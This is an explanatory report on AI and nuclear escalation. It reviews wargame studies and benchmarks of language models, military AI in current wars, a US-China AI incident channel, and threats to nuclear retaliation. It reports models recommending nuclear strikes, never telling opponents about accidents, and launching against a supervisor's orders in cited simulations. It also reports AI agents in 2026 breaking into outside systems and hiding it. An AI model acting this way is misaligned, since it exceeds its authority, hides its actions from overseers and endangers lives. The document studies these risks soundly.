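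Both versions come from the paper, which reports two different results of 95%, or 20 of 21 games. One result is that both sides made at least a nuclear signal, and the other is that at least one side reached a score of 450 (the level of a tactical strike) or higher. The exception to the second result was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signals.

The 95% in the second result is best treated as an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon. Threats to destroy cities score 850 or 950, so a game could count even if no weapon was fired. The scores also include the effects of accidents. The paper gives no separate figure for deliberate use.

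### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and reached the level of a tactical strike in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached that level in all of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude won all six of its games without deadlines but only two of six with them. Because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier, both Claude and Gemini predicted more of it just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply.

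A safety test that used only open-ended scenarios would therefore have made GPT-5.2 look far more cautious than it was. However, the deadline may not have caused the whole change, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. He does mention that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Running each scenario many times with and without a deadline would measure its effect more clearly.

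### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose one in any game, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory option the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 6.9% of the time.

Payne finds this alarming. He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give way, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game may explain it more simply. Because war is destructive, both sides can normally gain from a settlement, but in Payne's game one side's gain was always the other's loss, and no amount of destruction counted against the winner. A model that gave ground moved closer to defeat and got nothing in return. In some scenarios, Payne also warned the models that backing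 down would cause allies to defect.

Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by trading missiles in Turkey for missiles in Cuba. Payne's models had no way to make a binding exchange, so their refusal to concede is weak evidence about what they would advise in a crisis where a deal was available.

The accidents may be more informative, since the models could have explained them with no obvious downside. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about them, but none ever did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Governments set up hotlines to prevent this kind of mistake, and an adviser that never suggested using one would be dangerous even if it never recommended an attack.

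### A benchmark with much lower figures

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used short questions instead of long games. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that sells AI services and so has a commercial interest in how governments use the technology. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation in a crisis and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

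In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, with the lowest rate from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

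When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked one of these questions only once could easily mistake a chance result for the model's usual answer. More consistent models were not necessarily more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

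The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. In a smaller follow-up test, for example, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect. This increased the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models.

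Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always support arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The question format may exaggerate such refusals, since the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

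### Why the two experiments differ

Payne's 95% is the share of whole games in which a model reached a certain level at least once, while the benchmark's figure of less than 2% is a share of single answers, so the two can't be compared directly.

His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had a 10% chance of crossing the nuclear line, at least one decision would cross it in 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹).

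Payne's data allow a rough comparison of individual decisions. The models made about 616, excluding the last turn of each game. In one table, Payne counts 28 choices (about 5%) at the level of a tactical strike or higher. He also counts 268 nuclear-level actions of any kind (about 44%), including threats and signals. The benchmark's figures are under 2% for nuclear use and 8% to 23% for threats and use combined. The models were still more aggressive in Payne's games, but by a factor of perhaps two to five rather than fifty.

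Likely causes of the remaining difference are the extreme pressure in some of Payne's scenarios, the scoring system that rewarded escalation, and an opponent who could escalate in return. The range of options does not explain it, since nuclear options made up a smaller share of Payne's list (a third) than of the benchmark's (two-fifths). Models answering the benchmark's questions never saw what happened next. Real crises, like Payne's games, develop over many decisions, but real leaders also have to live with the damage.

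### Reasoning in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models became much more cautious when they reasoned in a different language. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a contest with its neighbour, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so launching them would guarantee victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions didn't mention civilians or morality. In one version Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, in another the two sides were level, and in a third Alpha was already certain to win.

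The table shows how often five of the models recommended a launch in English and in Japanese, with 30 runs for each figure.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
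| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other four models, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, usually launched in either language. Japanese seems to have made a difference only for some of the models that already hesitated in English.

The language the model reasoned in affected its decisions more than the language of the question. Touchent tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the version in which Alpha was already winning. When the question was in English, the model launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. When the question was in Japanese, it launched 80% of the time with English reasoning and 7% with Japanese reasoning.

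Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is closely tied to the experience of their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese brings out those associations. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral costs or millions of lives, although neither was in its instructions. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data to check it.

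Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about which language to reason in. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. That instruction seems harmless, and a government office might well include it to keep better records.

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of these experiments. It recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark, yet it launched in every English run of Touchent's scenario, even when Alpha was already winning. In Payne's games, its behavior ranged from restraint to repeated nuclear escalation. The same model can therefore look safe or reckless depending on the test. Touchent's scenario was an extreme case because it presented the decision as a move in a board game and told the model that its leaders expected it to win.

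### Experiments with people

A leader's decision may also depend on whether the other side has automated its weapons. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. Leaders would then have a reason to give up control, like a driver in the game of Chicken who throws away the steering wheel, even though a malfunction could start a war. But survey respondents risk nothing by standing firm or backing down, so real leaders might react differently.

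*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis simulation that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries played against a Russia run by ChatGPT. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with warships to protect it. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The players then disagreed about whether to keep pressing or hold back. Some felt constantly pressured by the speed of the AI's responses.

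The AI never made a nuclear threat and stayed below the threshold of open war. Experts on Russia thought it too logical and restrained, since the real Russian government often takes larger risks and makes nuclear threats in public. The AI was probably restrained partly because the instructions included a penalty for escalation. Payne's models escalated under rules that rewarded escalation. The two experiments also used different models and very different crises, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

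Wolfe was testing whether AI could play a convincing opponent. No second group faced a human-run Russia, so the game cannot show whether the attachés would have acted differently against people. It also does not show how commanders would behave if their own weapons and warning systems relied on AI, which matters more for the risk of an actual war.

### Whether the games reveal anything about real crises

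Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, think many people have misunderstood these experiments. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames are meant to study human judgement under pressure. The players draw on professional experience and unspoken beliefs, and afterwards they can discuss why they acted as they did. A game between language models has none of this, so it provides evidence about language models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

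They also doubt that the models' escalation is surprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn much more about the threats than about the doubts. Touchent's results fit this explanation, since reasoning in a language with a different literature on nuclear weapons produced more restraint.

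Payne already answered part of the objection in his paper, which came out two months earlier. He agrees that the models are not stand-ins for human leaders and describes the work as a study of "machine psychology". He thinks it matters because governments will increasingly use such models as advisers. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that AI already shapes human strategists' discussions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, which makes bad advice a more likely danger than a launch by a chatbot.

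Payne also considers whether the Cold War setting led the models to act out a familiar story. He argues that the setting cannot have determined their choices, because the three models behaved very differently in it. This only partly answers the concern, since the setting could have made all three more aggressive and still left differences between them.

The disagreement is over whether the models could also help strategists explore how crises unfold. Payne hopes they could, because they can play thousands of games that would be far too expensive to run with people. He says researchers would first have to establish where the models resemble human decision-makers and where they don't. That will be difficult for nuclear war, because nuclear-armed states have never fought one against each other, so there is no real case to check the models against. Researchers could compare models with people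 playing the same wargame, as Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024, but the models did not match the experts there.

More realistic scenarios may produce less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gave a language model military doctrine and historical cases, then ran the simulations hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually began when one side was about to lose a conventional war, not when its survival was at stake, and it was usually limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, which gives some reason to take the pattern seriously. But his article includes no figures and does not name the model, so readers cannot judge how strong the pattern was.

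On the evidence so far, Panda and Reddie are right about human crises. None of these experiments supports an estimate of how likely the United States and China are to use nuclear weapons against each other. The results are much more useful as warnings about AI advisers, which can give different advice when someone repeats a question, adds a deadline or changes the language. But a leader may ignore a model's recommendation, and these studies did not test how often people would follow it.

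### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released other models, and it is hard to say how far the results apply to those.

Some differences between companies' models seem to persist in later versions. In an earlier study of simple games of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and a colleague found that OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, Google's were ruthless and Anthropic's were flexible. Payne saw much the same differences in his nuclear games, which used later models.

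Other results suggest that models from the same developer can behave very differently. When the two sides were evenly matched and the question was in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's scenario, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time. More capable models are not necessarily more cautious either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour and models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A government that replaced its AI adviser with a newer version would need to test the new one from the beginning, with the instructions and documents its officials would use in a crisis.

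## Military AI already in use, and how smaller wars could draw in great powers

Armed forces already use AI in real wars. Most publicly described systems do narrower jobs, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, than the language models in crisis simulations. Great powers have not fought on both sides of any of these wars, but they arm and advise the combatants, sometimes station their own forces nearby, and learn from how the new weapons perform.

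### AI in the wars of 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine has produced the most public evidence. Ukraine's Avengers system uses machine vision, software that recognises objects in images, to scan drone footage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a Ukrainian deputy defence minister's 2024 statement that the system was detecting about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The government has therefore confirmed that it uses the system, but the figure is its own claim and doesn't measure accuracy. If one in ten detections were wrong, soldiers would have to catch about 1,200 mistakes a week.

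Russia's Lancet drone, which circles until it finds something to attack, carries a small Nvidia computer that can recognise targets in the last part of the flight. It is not clear from the hardware how often the drone chooses a target without an operator. According to Kempkey and colleagues, neither Russia nor Ukraine has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

The United States has confirmed some of its military uses of AI. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine vision had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked the results. Much less is public about language models. Axios reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which led to a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Axios does not say what Claude did,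 which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid. Elon Musk's company xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, but that does not show that anyone has relied on it in combat.

Accounts of how Israel used AI in its war in Gaza differ sharply. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often approved a target within seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In both accounts a human approves the strike, but they differ on how much that person really decides. The same problem affects promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

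### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed only that humans should control the decision itself.

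Even under the broader promise, an AI system could analyse satellite data, warn a president of an attack and recommend a response, as long as the president made the decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to interpret the incoming information. One of its five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into this system. That could affect what commanders see and how quickly they feel they must respond, though it would not let AI launch anything.

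Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, or nearly three a week, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Officers had to assess each one before they could rule out an attack. Suppose an AI system had taken over this screening and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred. It would have reported about 12 attacks that were not happening. If one alarm in 100,000 were real, and the system always recognised a real one, 99.9% of the alarms it confirmed would be false. These error rates are invented, but they show how a system that is right 99% of the time could still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack. Officers who had seen it correctly dismiss a thousand alarms might find it very hard to doubt the system when it did report one.

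A rival would also struggle to check whether a government was keeping its promise. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that a launch system needs a human to press a button, but not that the person would have time to question the computer's advice.

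The newest promise covers conventional weapons too, at least in the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any military decision, but might not break one about major actions.

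The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention a military agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Russia does not appear to have joined a military AI agreement in Shenzhen, since the three-way declaration published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

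### How a smaller war could become a great power war

Most research on AI and war is about direct confrontation between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask instead whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars between lesser powers could be an important source of catastrophic risk. In a proxy war, outside powers support opposing sides instead of fighting each other directly.

The authors' main examples are places where great powers already have forces or commitments. Chinese ships confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and a serious clash could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. At least six outside states provide material support in Sudan's civil war, and an agreement for a Russian naval base there could bring Russian and American warships close together in the Red Sea. India and Pakistan, which fought in May 2025,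 now have closer ties to rival great powers than they did during the Cold War.

Kempkey and colleagues represent the direct route to a great power war by multiplying four quantities:

*risk = rate of smaller wars × rate of great power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of successful de-escalation)*

They call the result the probability of great power conflict given a smaller war. But the formula includes how often smaller wars begin, so the result is easier to interpret as the expected number of great power wars per year.

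The paper does not put numbers into the formula, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose five smaller wars begin each year and great powers back opposing sides in 10% of them, or one every two years. If 20% of those escalate dangerously, one dangerous case occurs every ten years. If governments contain 95% of the dangerous cases, the result is one great power war every 200 years, or 0.5 per century.

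The table shows how AI might change this result. All the numbers are illustrative, and five smaller wars begin each year in every row.

| Illustrative case | Great powers on opposing sides | Dangerous escalation | Successful de-escalation | Great power wars per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 95% | 0.50 |
| More involvement and escalation | 12% | 24% | 95% | 0.72 |
| Less successful de-escalation | 10% | 20% | 90% | 1.00 |
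| Both of these changes | 12% | 24% | 90% | 1.44 |
| More involvement and escalation, but better de-escalation | 12% | 24% | 97.5% | 0.36 |

The result is most sensitive to the rate of successful de-escalation. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of failures and therefore the number of great power wars. In the last row, better crisis management more than offsets the increases in involvement and escalation.

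AI could plausibly raise or lower the risk that smaller wars draw in great powers. Cheap autonomous weapons could make it easier for a great power to support a proxy without sending troops. These weapons could also misidentify a target and hit another great power's ship or aircraft. Faked videos could make it harder for leaders to agree on what had happened. But AI could also improve early warning and help governments check disputed evidence quickly.

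The formula also treats the four quantities as independent, but Kempkey and colleagues doubt that they always are. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 partly because it could deny responsibility, which helped it avoid a direct clash with NATO. They think the sharper escalation came when Russia abandoned that approach and invaded openly. If deeper involvement through proxies sometimes makes escalation less likely, raising the first number should lower the second.

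### What the Cold War record says about the formula

The Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts, but Kempkey and colleagues count none that became a great power war. They argue that the risk was high throughout and that governments managed it, though sometimes only just. They credit this to direct communication between the superpowers, hours to make decisions, clear nuclear red lines, and enough distance between patrons and proxies to stop a clash from spreading. They worry that AI could weaken these safeguards, for example by leaving only seconds for a decision.

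The absence of a war does not prove that they are right. At the starting point in the table, the chance of getting through 45 years without a great power war would be about 80%, and with both harmful changes it would still be about 52%. Dangerous escalation may also have been rare, which could explain the absence of a war even without good crisis management. If only 2% of the proxy wars had escalated dangerously and governments had contained just half of those, the expected number of great power wars would be the same as at the starting point.

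Kempkey and colleagues therefore use other evidence that the danger was real. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41% of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. They also cite the false alarms of 1977 to 1984 and the rushed preparation of nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, during which a single crew was physically able to launch the missiles without authority. This evidence makes the Cold War look dangerous, but the false alarms and the lapse at Malmstrom do not measure how often proxy wars escalated, which the formula requires.

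The count of zero also depends on whether the Korean War, which began between two Korean governments, counts as a great power war. Kempkey and colleagues treat it only as the closest call. If China was already a great power in 1950, the Cold War contains one clear case of what the formula describes.

### Wars as testing grounds

Smaller wars might also make a great power war more likely even if they don't spread. In a second formula, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the usual rate of great power crises by the share that lead to war, then by a factor for the instability that smaller wars create. A factor of 1 means that smaller wars have no effect. For example, again with invented numbers, if great powers had a crisis every five years and 2% of crises led to war, there would be 0.4 great power wars per century. A factor of 1.25 would raise this to 0.5.

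Ukraine is the clearest example of how AI could affect this factor. Both sides have improved their drones under combat conditions that no test range could reproduce. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Iran has learned from Russia's use of Iranian Shahed drones and applied those lessons to weapons that it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other armed forces have responded to the war by spending more on autonomous weapons and defences against them.

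Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on large armoured assaults in Ukraine, and weapons that favour defenders may discourage attacks. The political scientist Paul Scharre, whom they cite, doubts that there is an AI arms race, because military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending did in past arms races. But the research they cite also finds that arms races are most dangerous between established rivals, which is a reason for concern about the United States and China.

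Overall, the authors think that more frequent smaller wars would probably increase the risk of great power war as AI advances, but that the increase could be small. They judge the direction of each effect but not its size, and they assume that capable AI will reach smaller states and armed groups. They do not estimate the risk of great power war or compare it numerically with the risk from smaller wars.

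This makes one of their conclusions hard to assess. They say the evidence gives little support to the usual view that smaller wars matter less than a tenth as much as great power conflict. But knowing that a risk increases isn't enough to determine whether it is within a factor of ten of another risk. Their evidence supports studying smaller wars more than it supports ranking their importance relative to great power conflict.

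### AI agents that enter outside systems

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to computer systems outside the companies testing or running them. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, hundreds of agents took part in one intrusion and tried to hide it, and Australia said that another agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that found a similar intrusion in its networks might reasonably suspect a rival, because the traffic could come from the rival's territory and the attempt to hide it would look deliberate. It would have less reason to retaliate in peacetime, since states regularly find foreign spies in their networks without going to war. The danger would be greater if the agent had entered a military warning system during a crisis, when officials might have little time to investigate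 and expect an attack to begin that way. No government is publicly known to have mistaken one of the 2026 intrusions for an attack by a rival state.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for such cases after a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI incidents". Both also promise a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, but neither defines an incident.

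Experts interviewed by VOA differed on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings, but it could exclude a harmless intrusion into a military network, the kind that might alarm the other side most.

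A government can give a warning only if it knows about the incident, so Triolo thinks both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Getting the other government to believe the warning is harder, because a state that had attacked deliberately would also have good reason to call the attack an accident. The sender could make its explanation more credible by shutting down the agent and handing over technical records. But those records might reveal how the sender's systems work, and Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

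Progress since September has been mostly verbal. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about the guardrails or when negotiations would begin. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep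 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Trump's announcement was still a change of position. Before the September summit, he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted that the competition would continue. Rivals can keep competing while they maintain an incident channel, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they continued building nuclear weapons after opening their hotline. But the channel needs people on both sides who will answer, and by the end of November neither government had publicly shown that it had them in place.

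### Why there may be no known AI crisis yet

AI is not publicly known to have caused a crisis between great powers. This is only mildly reassuring, because armed forces have used the newest systems for only a short time. Even if AI caused one such crisis every ten years on average, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in the five years from 2022 to 2026. The systems are also changing quickly, so the absence of crises caused by target-recognition software is weak evidence about what will happen when commanders rely on AI for strategic advice.

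Secrecy makes the record harder to interpret. American officials hid part of the deal that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis until 1989, and a government would have at least as much reason to hide an error by its own warning software. Investigators might not recognise AI's role even with full access to the records. If an officer ordered a strike after reading a language model's mistaken summary, the files might show only a human decision.

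## Whether AI could weaken nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence between great powers depends on each side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a state could destroy all of its rival's weapons in one blow, it could threaten the rival with little fear of retaliation. The rival would then have a strong reason to use its weapons before it lost them. As far as anyone outside government knows, no state can currently destroy all of another great power's nuclear weapons in this way. Researchers disagree about whether AI could make such a strike possible, but some who doubt it still think the fear of one would be dangerous.

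### How states protect their weapons

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single kind of attack could destroy them all. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies entirely on submarines.

Silos are the easiest of these to hit because they cannot move. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals from counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the research, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. An attacker would have needed about 25 of the older warheads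 for a 90% chance of destroying one silo, but only one of the newer ones.

Retaliation depends heavily on submarines and mobile launchers, and on the command networks that carry the order to fire. An attacker could try to prevent it by destroying all the weapons, disabling the command networks or intercepting the missiles that survived. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a 2025 article on AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, discussed these threats in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable enough to end mutually assured destruction, unless it advances much faster than other states can adapt.

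### Ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. The table shows how this changes with the number of submarines at sea and the attacker's success rate.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives: 1 at sea | 3 at sea | 10 at sea |
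|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

One surviving submarine could be enough to retaliate, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a government would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, even a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would be far too low to justify an attack.

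But few navies can keep their whole fleet at sea. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) counts eleven Russian missile submarines, but assumes that satellites can see any in port. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* describes submarines as both the most survivable part of the American arsenal and the most brittle, because losing one boat, or just losing contact with it, removes all its missiles at once.

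The calculation also depends on assuming that each submarine's chance of being destroyed is independent of what happens to the others. Suppose a new sensor has a 90% chance of exposing every submarine and a 10% chance of exposing none. Each submarine still has a 90% chance of being found and destroyed, but the chance that any survive falls from 65% to 10%.

According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. The Soviet submarines shared weaknesses. They were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But if an attacker relied on the new sensor to find all ten submarines and it failed, all ten would survive, and the attacker could not test the sensor beforehand by sinking them.

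### Searching the ocean

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that may pick up a submarine's wake. It could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine once it has been found.

The main obstacle to detecting submarines is noise. Stefanick explains that software searching a large area of ocean must decide thousands or even millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms an hour. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss quiet submarines. Larger sensors and longer listening times help, but only up to a point, because the ocean distorts sound randomly. A submarine can also move into an area that the searcher has already covered. Nuclear submarines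 are so hard to hear that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, works better against quiet submarines than listening alone does. But a submarine can generally hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, which gives it time to escape.

Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) suggests searching for submarines from space. A large group of radar satellites would look for wakes, and laser satellites would detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then track them. But Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably track submarines that stay deep and move slowly, as missile submarines can. Most of today's drones also have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances,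 so the plan would need big improvements in both satellites and drones.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, assuming that the United States, China and Russia improve their sensors at a similar pace. Sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home, where Russian and Chinese missile submarines usually patrol, so similar progress would help the defender more. Pimpale, by contrast, describes a world in which one state has a large lead in AI. Both could be right, and whether AI weakens retaliation may depend more on how far one state is ahead than on how good the technology becomes.

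### Finding trucks

Mobile launchers seem an easier target for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train software to recognise them. American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but they had far fewer sensors than forces have today and processed data much more slowly.

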